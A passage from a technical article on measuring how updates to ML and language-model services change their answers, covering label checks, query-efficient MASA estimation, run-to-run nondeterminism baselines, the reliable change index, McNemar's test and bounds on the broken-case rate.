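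The first version of the study reported only the strict result. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected in 2023 that the study confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. They also criticised its mathematics test, in which models had to say whether a number was prime, because every number in it was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would get a perfect score and one that always answered "not prime" would get zero, although neither could tell primes from other numbers.

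Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the paper, adding the results for cleaned code and testing 500 primes together with 500 numbers that aren't prime. GPT-4's accuracy on this mixed set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version answered "not prime" for 98.7% of the numbers and correctly identified only 12 of the 500 primes. A test with primes alone would have put its accuracy at 2.4% and suggested that it systematically gave wrong answers, but its accuracy on the mixed set was close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

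The fall from 84.0% is still large, but much of it seems to come from a change in behaviour. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, but GPT-4's average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, too few for any steps. Without that instruction, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a drop of 8.6 points instead of 32.9. The June version didn't work through the steps under this prompt, though it may still have been able to.

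The rule for extracting an answer from a reply can matter as much as the format. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then work through the steps, sometimes correctly concluding that the number was prime. Such a reply counts as wrong if the rule takes the first answer and right if it takes the last. GPT-3.5 scored 49.6% in March and 76.2% in June, when it usually worked through the steps before answering. Some of the cases counted as fixed may therefore already have had correct reasoning in March.

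Software that parses the answers can also make an update appear to fix answers that were already right. The researchers tested a program that uses a language model to search Wikipedia and requires each reply to be in a set format. With GPT-4, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. But in one example, the March version found the right answer and the program returned an error because it couldn't parse the reply.

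A customer should therefore mark every answer twice, once for content and once for whether the customer's software can use it. The format score matters because a program that ran GPT-4's code directly would have failed in June on at least 21 problems it had solved in March, however good the code was. The customer could fix that failure by adding a short step to remove the triple quotes, and would then have the better model, but a wrong algorithm would be harder to fix.

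Customers who save the raw outputs can try a new marking rule without sending more requests, but they must apply it to both versions' outputs. A rule written to fit the old version's outputs will favour that version. For example, when the researchers asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the word.

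### Checking the labels of changed cases

Some cases count as broken only because the test set has the wrong label. Suppose a harmless email is labeled "spam". An update that changes the prediction from "spam" to "not spam" has corrected a mistake, but the comparison counts the case as broken. When there are only two possible labels, every wrong label on a case whose prediction changed causes a fixed case to be counted as broken, or a broken case as fixed.

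Correcting bad labels only among the broken cases favours the new version. The spam filter's update had 90 fixed and 60 broken cases. Suppose that 12 of the broken cases and 8 of the fixed ones have wrong labels. Correcting all 20 gives 94 fixed and 56 broken cases, for a net gain of 38. If the reviewer checks only the broken cases, the result is 102 fixed and 48 broken, for a net gain of 54, because the 8 wrong labels among the fixed cases are left uncorrected.

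A reviewer should check every changed case, or a random sample of them, without knowing which version gave which answer. Ideally, the reviewer labels each input without seeing either prediction. If the answers are too long or varied for that, the reviewer can compare the two in random order, with version names and any formatting that would identify the version removed. A second reviewer can label the same cases independently. If the reviewers conclude that both answers are acceptable, the case is neither fixed nor broken.

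The review should also include some unchanged cases. Correcting their labels can't make them fixed or broken, because both versions gave the same answer, but it changes both accuracies and every rate that uses one of them as a denominator. For the spam filter, a reviewer could get the 150 changed emails mixed with 150 of the 850 unchanged ones. If 3 of those 150 unchanged emails have wrong labels, about 17 of the 850 probably do. Mixing the two groups also keeps the reviewer from assuming that the versions disagree on every email. The customer should publish the counts from before and after the corrections, so that readers can judge how much the results depend on the corrections.

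### MASA: testing with fewer queries

Most services charge for each request, so running a large test set after every suspected update can be expensive. Chen, Cai and colleagues designed MASA (ML API Shift Assessment) to estimate the change in a service's confusion matrix, $\Delta C = C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}$, with fewer requests. Each cell of the matrix is the share of inputs with a given correct label and a given predicted label. The changes in the cells for correct predictions add up to the net gain.

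The method needs a large labelled test set and the old confusion matrix. It works as follows:

1. Divide the test set into groups by correct label and difficulty. The difficulty can be a rough estimate, such as the confidence of a cheap open-source model.
2. Send the service two random inputs from each group.
3. Estimate how much the service's answers vary within each group.
4. Send one more input from the group where it is likely to improve the estimate most, and update that group's figures.
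5. Repeat step 4 until the query budget runs out.
6. Weight each group's results by its share of the test set, add them up into a new matrix, and subtract the old one.

The measure of variation in step 3 is

$$\sigma_g^2 = 1 - \sum_j \mu_{g,j}^2,$$

where $\mu_{g,j}$ is the share of group $g$ that gets label $j$. This is the chance that two random inputs from the group get different labels. If the service gives every picture of a dog the label "dog", the value is 0, and a few queries are enough. If it gives half of the cat pictures one label and half another, the value is 0.5, and a reliable estimate takes many more.

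If the variation were known in advance, the best number of queries for each group would be proportional to $p_g\sigma_g$, where $p_g$ is the group's share of the test set. Take two groups of equal size. One gets two labels in a 90–10 split, so $\sigma$ is 0.42, and the other gets them in a 50–50 split, so $\sigma$ is 0.71. Out of 1,000 queries, 375 should go to the first group and 625 to the second. Because MASA has to estimate the variation as it goes along, it chooses the group with the highest value of

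$$\frac{p_g}{n_g}\left(\hat{\sigma}_g + \sqrt[4]{\frac{c}{n_g}}\right).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of queries the group has had so far, $\hat{\sigma}_g$ is the current estimate of $\sigma_g$, and $c$ is a constant, which the researchers set to 1. The second term in the brackets is large for groups with few queries, so MASA still queries a group whose first answers happened to agree.

Chen, Cai and colleagues tested MASA on the 12 pairs of service and dataset whose accuracy had changed by more than one point. They counted the queries needed to reduce the estimated matrix's total error (the square root of the summed squared errors of its cells) to 1% with 95% probability. Random sampling took between 15,200 and 20,800 queries, and MASA took between 1,100 and 10,300. MASA used 51% fewer queries than random sampling for Amazon's service on film reviews and 94% fewer for Google's on one set of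 spoken digits. The paper's summary gives the reduction as up to 90%.

MASA saves fewer queries, or none, on small test sets. It needed between 3,300 and 4,200 queries for the three services tested on DIGIT, which contains only 2,000 recordings. Sending each recording once would have taken fewer queries and given the complete matrix. A large number of labels also increases the number of queries needed. With 1,000 labels and three levels of difficulty, the two starting queries per group total 6,000.

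A more serious limitation is that two versions can have the same confusion matrix and still disagree on many cases, as in this invented test with six emails:

| Email | Correct label | Old version | New version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | spam | not spam | broken |
| 2 | spam | not spam | spam | fixed |
| 3 | spam | spam | spam | right under both |
| 4 | not spam | not spam | spam | broken |
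| 5 | not spam | spam | not spam | fixed |
| 6 | not spam | not spam | not spam | right under both |

Both versions correctly label two of the three spam emails and two of the three harmless ones. Their confusion matrices are identical, so even a perfect estimate of $\Delta C$ would be zero in every cell. But the update changed four of the six labels, two of them from right to wrong. MASA can detect a shift in the balance of errors at low cost, but it can't replace a case-by-case comparison.

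A customer who has saved the old version's prediction for every case can make part of that comparison with the same queries. Each new answer shows whether that case is fixed, broken or unchanged. The broken share of the whole test set is the average of the groups' broken shares, weighted by $p_g$. A simple average over the queried cases would probably be too high, because MASA sends more queries to the groups where answers vary most, and those groups are likely to contain more broken cases.

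## Separating the update from run-to-run variation

A case-by-case comparison can overcount broken cases because many language models answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Some answers would have gone from right to wrong without any update. The *re-run baseline* is the share of answers that change when the same version runs twice on the same inputs. Only a share of changed answers above this baseline is evidence that the update affected the answers.

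### Why the same version gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely piece. Some services accept a *seed*, a number that makes the random picks repeatable.

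Neither setting guarantees the same answer, because the probabilities can shift slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), this is the main reason answers vary at temperature zero, since the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A seed doesn't prevent this, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, because it controls only the random picks.

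Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

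As with compression, small shifts matter most when two choices are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The variation also depends on the number format. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the most likely piece fluctuated 5 to 11 times as much in BF16 as in FP16, which keeps more digits.

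Some set-ups are perfectly repeatable. Khan and Tiwari re-ran their small decision model at full precision on one machine, with different batch sizes and with the inputs in reverse order, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed. Customers of commercial services rarely have that much control. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as OpenAI's own service and Microsoft's Azure. The models judged whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, using the labels "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". Each of the 14 combinations of model and route received the same 70 prompts five times a day on two days, and 12 of the combinations changed at least one label.

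The chance that two runs within a day gave different labels ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 13.7% for GPT-6 Luna through Azure. Eight of the 14 combinations of model and service rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero, but its label still varied on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service. Suzuki also ran an open model, Gemma 4, on a private server that handled eight requests at once. Every output was identical with batch-independent software, but the label varied on 5 of the 70 prompts without it.

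### How many false broken cases to expect

Let $p$ be the probability that a version answers a particular question correctly in one run. If an update changes nothing, comparing one run before it with one independent run after it will still falsely show the question as broken (right before, wrong after) with probability $p(1-p)$, and as fixed with the same probability. The two runs therefore disagree on correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$.

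| Success probability | Two runs disagree | False broken case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |

False fixed cases are as likely as false broken ones, so on average they cancel out in the net gain, but the false broken cases still inflate the broken share. If a model has a success probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 questions, running it twice will show about 90 broken and 90 fixed cases. Another model with the same 90% accuracy might always get the same 900 questions right and the same 100 wrong, so running it twice would show none. The baseline therefore has to be measured because it can't be calculated from accuracy.

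Even at temperature zero, some answers change between runs of the same model. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated runs at this setting with four models on three tests, and between 0.2% and 4.9% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. At the upper end, an unchanged model would seem to have broken about 2.4% of the answers.

To compare two versions, write $p_i$ and $p'_i$ for the old and new success probabilities on question $i$, and $n$ for the number of questions. Let $D$ be the average chance that a run of the old version and a run of the new one disagree on correctness, and let $R$ and $R'$ be the average chances that two runs of the same version disagree. Then

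$$D - \frac{R + R'}{2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p'_i - p_i)^2.$$

The left side is the excess of cross-version change over the re-run baseline. It is zero only if no success probability changed. A question that goes from always right to always wrong adds 1 to the sum, but one whose success probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6 adds only 0.09. The share of questions that the update affected is therefore at least as large as the excess.

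The same reasoning works for answers that nobody has marked right or wrong. $D$, $R$ and $R'$ are then the chances that two runs give different answers, and each question again adds between 0 and 1 to the sum. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou re-ran GPT-3.5 on opinion questions, 2.8% of the answers changed in one case and 7.0% in the other, for an average baseline of 4.9%. Between the March and June 2023 versions, 27% of the answers to the same 1,506 questions changed, about 22 points above the baseline. The update therefore changed how GPT-3.5 tended to answer at least 22% of the questions.

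### Measuring the baseline

A customer can estimate the baseline and the excess as follows:

1. Run each version $K$ times on every case, at least twice, alternating between the versions and spreading the runs over several days.
2. For each case, count the right answers from the old version, $c$, and from the new version, $c'$.
3. Calculate how often two runs of the old version disagree, $2c(K-c)/[K(K-1)]$, and do the same for the new version.
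4. Calculate how often the two versions disagree, $[c(K-c') + c'(K-c)]/K^2$.
5. Average each figure over all cases, and subtract the mean of the two baselines from the cross-version figure.

Suppose the old version answers a question correctly in 9 runs out of 10 and the new one in 6. If each old run is paired with each new run, the versions disagree in 42% of pairs. Two runs of the old version disagree 20% of the time and two runs of the new one 53%, which averages about 37%, so the excess disagreement between versions is about 5 points. For a single question this estimate is very rough and can be negative, but the average over hundreds of questions is useful.

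A service can seem more stable than it is if all the runs are done on one afternoon. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but on the second day the label was different for one prompt through one of Google's routes and for two prompts through the other. Google may have altered something without changing the model's name. If the customer alternates between the old and new versions, such a change affects both at about the same time and is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the update.

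One repeat may also be too few. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, researchers started the same 4-bit model on a server three times with identical settings. Of 2,400 decisions, 4 differed between the second and third starts, but 22 differed between the first start and either of the others. Compressing the model to 4 bits had changed 136 decisions, so the effect was clearly real, but a baseline of 4 would have exaggerated its size relative to the noise. The baseline also varied between models and between compressed copies of the same model, so the old version's baseline can't be used for the new version.

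The baseline for run-to-run variation applies only to the exact wording of the test. Faghih and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B questions from a test of common misconceptions at a temperature of 0.7. The correctness of its answers differed in 6.6% of pairs of runs with the same wording, but in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings of the same question.

Repeated runs also make it easier to detect a change in accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation usually adds more uncertainty than the limited number of questions does. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 8 points for a question-by-question comparison of single runs to be statistically significant. Averaging over many runs reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

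If repeating the whole test many times is too expensive, the customer can run each version twice on every case and then rerun only the cases that changed. The estimates for those cases should use only the reruns. A case is listed as broken because the old version happened to be right and the new one happened to be wrong in the first runs, so including those runs would make the drop look larger than it is.

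### The reliable change index

An average excess doesn't identify which questions the update affected. Cacioli tried to identify them with a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has improved by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, 500 from each of the four fields, and each had ten options. All four Llama and Qwen models answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. A version's score on a question, $\hat p_i$, is the share of its ten answers that were right.

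The *reliable change index* (RCI) divides the change in a question's score by an estimate of its error:

$$\mathrm{RCI}_i = \frac{\hat p'_i - \hat p_i}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SEM}^2 + \mathrm{SEM}'^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SEM} = \mathrm{SD}(\hat p)\sqrt{1 - r}.$$

SEM is the standard error of measurement for one version, and $\mathrm{SD}(\hat p)$ is the standard deviation of its scores across questions. The reliability $r$ measures how well one half of the ten runs predicts the other half, corrected for each half having fewer runs than the full set. It is close to 1 if the same questions are easy and the same ones are hard in both halves. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual limits for 5% significance.

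Cacioli gave the results for all questions and again after removing those whose score was 0 or 1 in both versions.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Smallest reliable change in score | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| All 2,000 questions: improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| All 2,000 questions: deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Questions left after removal | 952 | 652 |
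| Of these: improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Of these: deteriorated | 28.4% | 39.0% |

The index shows that the gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points combine changes in both directions, many of them large. Half of the reliably changed questions moved by at least 0.5 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the index with single runs at temperature zero. These missed 179 of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed, or 42%. In the other direction, the single runs showed 329 flips, and the index did not confirm 83 of them, or 25%. (The paper's abstract describes this as 25% of unchanged questions, but 83 is only about 5% of those.)

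### Problems with the index

Cacioli used one value of $S_{\text{diff}}$ for all questions in a pair, although results vary far more on some questions than on others. Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 questions wrong in all ten runs and 524 right in all ten. Results on these questions did not vary, so including them lowers the overall error estimate. The index then uses that estimate for questions where the model is close to guessing.

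If runs are independent, the number of right answers to each question follows a binomial distribution. With ten runs per version and an unchanged success probability $p$, the difference between the two scores therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/10}$. At $p = 0.5$, this is 0.22, so a change would have to exceed 1.96 × 0.22, or about 0.44, to be distinguished from chance. The Llama threshold was 0.167. Scores move in steps of 0.1, so for both pairs the published threshold requires a difference of at least two right answers in ten.

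| Success probability in both versions | Change needed to exceed chance | Unchanged questions that move by 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 1% |

Even if an update did nothing, half of the questions that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly would thus count as reliably changed. Cacioli argues that using a single error estimate is cautious, because separate estimates for easy and hard questions classified even more changes as reliable. But the binomial calculation shows that a single estimate is not cautious enough for any question of medium difficulty.

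The Llama counts also conflict. The rates for the full test add up to 21.3%, or 426 changed questions, but the rates for the 952 remaining questions give 591 (321 improvements and 270 deteriorations). Part of the test can't contain more changed questions than the whole. The paper's averages are consistent with an accidental use of two thresholds, with 591 questions moving by at least 0.2 and 426 by at least 0.3, but the paper doesn't mention a second threshold. For Qwen, both sets of rates give 560 changed questions.

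A permutation check, which shuffles the data at random many times and counts how often the shuffled data look like the real result, was meant to show that the changes exceeded chance. The upper limits for chance were 229 improvements and 229 deteriorations for Llama, and 299 of each for Qwen. Both Llama counts and Qwen's 306 improvements exceeded these limits, but Qwen's 254 deteriorations did not.

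These limits are almost exactly what results from randomly labeling each of 426 and 560 changed questions as improved or deteriorated. The check therefore seems to have swapped the old and new labels on whole sets of ten runs, which reverses a change but doesn't make it smaller. That tests whether improvements and deteriorations are out of balance, not whether either exceeds noise, so Qwen's result is not evidence that its deteriorations were noise. Llama's 270 deteriorations exceeded their limit only because the limit was based on 426 changes and the count on 591. With 591 changes, the limit would be about 315.

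The comparison with single runs has the same weakness, since some of the 179 "missed" changes may be noise. The two methods also measure different things. If a model's chance of choosing the right option falls from 0.9 to 0.6, that option is still the most likely one, so a customer who runs the model at temperature zero will usually still get the right answer.

A cautious recalculation still supports the main finding that the updates made both models worse on some questions despite small net gains. Across the 952 Llama questions, scores moved up or down by an average of 0.31, equivalent to about 295 right answers in total. With ten runs per version, noise alone moves a score by an average of 0.18 at most, so it accounts for no more than 171 of the 295. At least 124 are then real gains and losses. Since the net gain was only 32 questions (1.6% of 2,000), the losses must come to at least 46,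 or 2.3% of the test. The same calculation for Qwen gives losses of at least 6.6%. However, the rates of 21% and 28% are not dependable estimates of how many questions changed.

### Estimating each question's change separately

A better test uses each question's own results. Fisher's exact test pools the 20 answers from the two versions and calculates how often a random division into two groups of ten would be at least as uneven as the real one. The result is about 3% for a fall from 10 right answers to 5 and about 9% for a fall from 10 to 6, so only the first is significant at the usual 5% level. With thousands of questions, some changes will look significant by chance, so the customer should use a stricter level or a method that limits the share of false alarms.

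The number of runs determines how small a change such a test can detect. Cacioli recommends at least three runs per question because the reliability of the whole test is above 0.9 with three. But reliability describes how well the scores separate easy questions from hard ones. With three runs per version, even a fall from three right answers to none has a 10% chance of happening at random, so no single question could count as changed. With the ten runs Cacioli used, the test can detect only large changes, while with the 50 runs Xu and Wu used, it can detect a change of about 0.2 even at $p = 0.5$.

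When many runs are too expensive, a *hierarchical model* can make better use of a few. It assumes that the success probabilities of all questions come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the whole test. If most questions barely change between versions, a moderate drop on one question is probably noise, so the model reduces its estimate of that drop. Cacioli also describes a model of this kind as a better fit for the data than a single error estimate.

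The simplest Bayesian version assumes that every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $c$ right answers in $K$ runs, the best estimate is then $(c+1)/(K+2)$. If a question goes from 9 right answers in 10 runs to 6, the estimates are 0.83 and 0.58, and the probability that the new version is worse on that question is 93%. That probability is too high if most questions are known to be stable, because the calculation treats the two versions as unrelated. A full hierarchical model would include a probability that the question's success probability didn't change. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* applies similar Bayesian estimates to models' overall scores, and reports that they give more stable rankings than the usual measures, with fewer runs.

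For each question, the hierarchical model estimates the probability that the success rate fell by more than a chosen amount, such as 0.2. The average of these probabilities estimates the share of questions that the update made worse by more than that amount. A customer can choose the amount to suit the application, and doesn't have to classify every uncertain question as broken or unchanged.

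## Testing the net gain and bounding the broken rate

Test results would depend on chance even if a model gave the same answer in every run, because a test set contains only a few of the cases that the model will meet. The spam filter's update fixed 90 emails out of 1,000 and broke 60, but another 1,000 emails from the same users might have given 80 fixed and 70 broken. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating test questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of possible questions. The customer wants to know whether the new version is more accurate on the whole pool and how much of the pool the update breaks. The two need separate tests because an update can clearly raise accuracy and still break more cases than the customer can accept.

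### McNemar's test

Only fixed and broken cases can make the two accuracies differ, because every other case counts the same in both. If the two versions are equally accurate on the whole pool, a case drawn at random is as likely to be fixed as broken. The fixed and broken cases in the test set then behave like tosses of a fair coin. The psychologist Quinn McNemar based a statistical test on this idea in 1947.

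Let $F$ and $B$ be the numbers of fixed and broken cases. The exact version of the test calculates how often $F + B$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the observed cases did:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(F,B)}\binom{F+B}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{F+B}.$$

If $F = B$, $p$ is 1. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if $p$ is below 5%. The factor of 2 accounts for uneven splits in either direction. A customer who decides before the test to look only for a loss can omit this factor.

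With more than a few dozen fixed and broken cases, there is a simpler approximation. Each toss moves the difference $F - B$ up or down by 1, so with a fair coin its average is 0 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{F+B}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$z = \frac{F-B}{\sqrt{F+B}},$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. These three updates all raise accuracy by 3 points on 1,000 emails:

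| Fixed | Broken | $z$ | Exact $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 5.5 | 2 in a billion |
| 90 | 60 | 2.4 | 1.8% |
| 166 | 136 | 1.7 | 9.5% |

The gain is the same, but the evidence for it gets weaker as the number of broken cases rises. In the third result, three points is still the best estimate of the gain, but two equally accurate versions would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

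The exact test is overly cautious on small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-alarm rate of each version of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test's rate averaged only 2.0%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from $p$. Its false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For the update with 90 fixed and 60 broken cases, the mid-p version lowers $p$ from 1.8% to 1.5%.

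A reader who has only the two accuracies and the prediction overlap can still apply a cautious form of the test. $F + B$ can't be larger than the number of changed predictions, so using that number in the formula gives the smallest possible $z$. IBM's speech service got 66 more of the 2,000 spoken digits right in 2021 than in 2020, and 412 predictions changed. So $z$ is at least 66/√412, or 3.2, however many of the changes were from one wrong digit to another. The gain is significant if the recordings are independent, which they may not be if a few speakers made them all.

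### A confidence interval for the net gain

A significant result shows that there is a gain, but not how large it is. For that, the customer needs a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of repeated tests. Score each fixed case as +1, each broken case as −1 and every other case as 0. The average score is the net gain $\Delta$, and its standard error on $n$ cases is

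$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{F + B - \frac{(F-B)^2}{n}}.$$

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gain. With 90 fixed and 60 broken cases, the standard error is 1.22 points and the interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points.

A common mistake is to calculate a margin of error for each accuracy separately and combine the two as if they came from different test sets:

$$SE_{\text{indep}} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a) + a'(1-a')}{n}}.$$

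For accuracies of 80% and 83%, this formula gives a standard error of 1.74 points and an interval from −0.4 to 6.4, so the gain no longer seems significant. The update that fixed 166 emails and broke 136 has exactly the same interval, because independent errors would produce those numbers. Using this formula in effect assumes that the update broke 136 emails when it broke only 60.

Treating the two models' accuracies as independent can hide a real loss. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared altered language models with their originals on 25,282 questions. Using 8-bit numbers in part of one Llama model's working memory lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the loss was more than four standard errors from zero. Assuming independence would raise the standard error to about 0.44 points, and the loss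 would be less than two standard errors from zero.

### How many cases a test needs

Before collecting data, a customer can calculate how many cases are needed to detect a gain of a given size. Let $d$ be the share of cases that are fixed or broken. If there is no true gain, the standard error is $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the observed gain has to exceed 1.96 times that to be significant. If the true gain is $\Delta$, the observed gain varies around $\Delta$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{(d-\Delta^2)/n}$. For an 80% chance of a significant result, known as 80% *power*, $\Delta$ must be 0.84 of these standard errors above the threshold:

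$$\Delta = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + 0.84\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\Delta^2}.$$

The table shows what is needed to detect a gain of one point. The last column assumes two labels, so every changed prediction either fixes or breaks a case.

| Fixed or broken share | Cases needed | Changed predictions among them |
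|---|---|---|
| 1% (nothing broken) | 780 | 8 |
| 2% | 1,600 | 31 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 780 |
| 19% | 14,900 | 2,800 |

This is the statistical form of Cormier and colleagues' complaint that needless changes make an improvement harder to prove. If the customer labels only the changed predictions, as *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) recommends, the number of labels needed rises even faster than the number of cases. Raising the share of changed predictions from 2% to 10% multiplies the number of cases by 5 and the number of labels by 25.

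Cormier and colleagues estimate that proving a one-point gain requires labelling 10 changed predictions if 1% of predictions change, and almost 1,000 if 19% do. The second figure is optimistic. According to their table, at least 527 of 1,000 changes must be improvements to pass the test, but the expected number is 526, so the test would succeed only about half the time.

The customer has to estimate $d$ in advance. Running both versions on unlabelled inputs gives the changed share, which is an upper limit on $d$. Wang's rule of thumb for language models is that the variance of the paired difference, $d - \Delta^2$, is often close to $a(1-a)$. At 80% accuracy that is 0.16, about the same as in the spam example. With $d$ at 15%, detecting a three-point gain with 80% power takes about 1,300 emails, so a test with 1,000 would miss it about three times in ten. Miller suggests that new tests should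 have at least 1,000 questions, based on a similar example with a three-point difference. For a one-point gain, 1,000 questions is far too few unless the update changes very little.

Kübler and colleagues propose saving money by dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the test almost in half but kept 86% of the fixed and broken cases from one compression method and 89% of those from another. The shortened test works well for detecting a net loss but poorly for measuring the broken rate. It overstates the rate for ordinary questions, and it leaves out questions the old version always got right, whose answers users are least likely to check.

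### An upper bound on the broken rate

A test of the net gain can't show that an update breaks few cases. In the same study, an 8-bit copy of the Llama model was 0.04 points more accurate than the original, and Kübler and colleagues conclude that the copy raises no concerns about accuracy. But 8.7% of its answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and about half of those, 4.3% of all answers, were broken. Re-running the original produced only 1.3% such changes, so run-to-run variation explains little of the difference.

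Suppose that a customer tolerates a broken rate up to some limit, which depends on what a new mistake costs. An observed rate below the limit is not enough, because the test may have missed broken cases by luck. The customer needs an upper bound, the highest true rate $b_U$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result. The exact 95% bound is the rate at which a test would find $B$ or fewer broken cases only 5% of the time:

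$$\sum_{k=0}^{B}\binom{n}{k}b_U^{\,k}(1-b_U)^{n-k} = 0.05.$$

Most spreadsheets can calculate this upper bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $B + 1$ and $n - B$. *RubricWorld* (2026) uses the bound to decide whether to accept changes to the marking guides that language models follow when grading answers. It accepts a change only if a lower bound on the repairs is high enough and the upper bound on the damage is low enough.

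If the test finds no broken cases, the equation reduces to $(1-b_U)^n = 0.05$, and $b_U$ is approximately $3/n$, which is known as the *rule of three*. A test of 300 cases with no broken ones still allows a true broken rate of about 1%.

| Broken cases found | Bound with 300 cases | Bound with 1,000 cases | Bound with 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
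| 5 | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

For the three updates with the same gain, the upper bounds on the broken rate are 0.3%, 7.4% and 15.5%. A customer with a limit of 7% should not accept the second update on this evidence, even though its gain is significant and its observed broken rate is 6%.

A small test can also reject a good update. If the limit is 1% and the true broken rate is 0.5%, a test of 300 cases has only a 22% chance of finding no broken cases, and a single broken case pushes the upper bound above the limit. To accept such an update 80% of the time, the customer needs about 1,900 cases and can allow up to 12 broken ones.

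The usual formula for a margin of error, based on the normal distribution, is unsuitable here because it gives a margin of zero when no cases break, as if the update could never break anything. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow on small tests. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They consider the exact method too cautious and prefer either Wilson's interval, an improved approximation, or a Bayesian one. When none of 300 cases break, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.9% and the exact bound is 1.0%. The exact bound is safer for a limit meant to protect users because it is slightly higher.

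### Related cases

These formulas all assume that the test cases are independent. Test sets often contain groups of related cases, such as several emails from one sender or several questions about one passage, and an update tends to affect a whole group in the same way. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

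For a comparison of two versions, Miller's formula simplifies to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\left(F_c - B_c - n_c\Delta\right)^2},$$

where group $c$ has $n_c$ cases, of which the update fixed $F_c$ and broke $B_c$. If fixed and broken cases are spread evenly over the groups, the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If one sender accounts for most of the broken emails, it is much larger.

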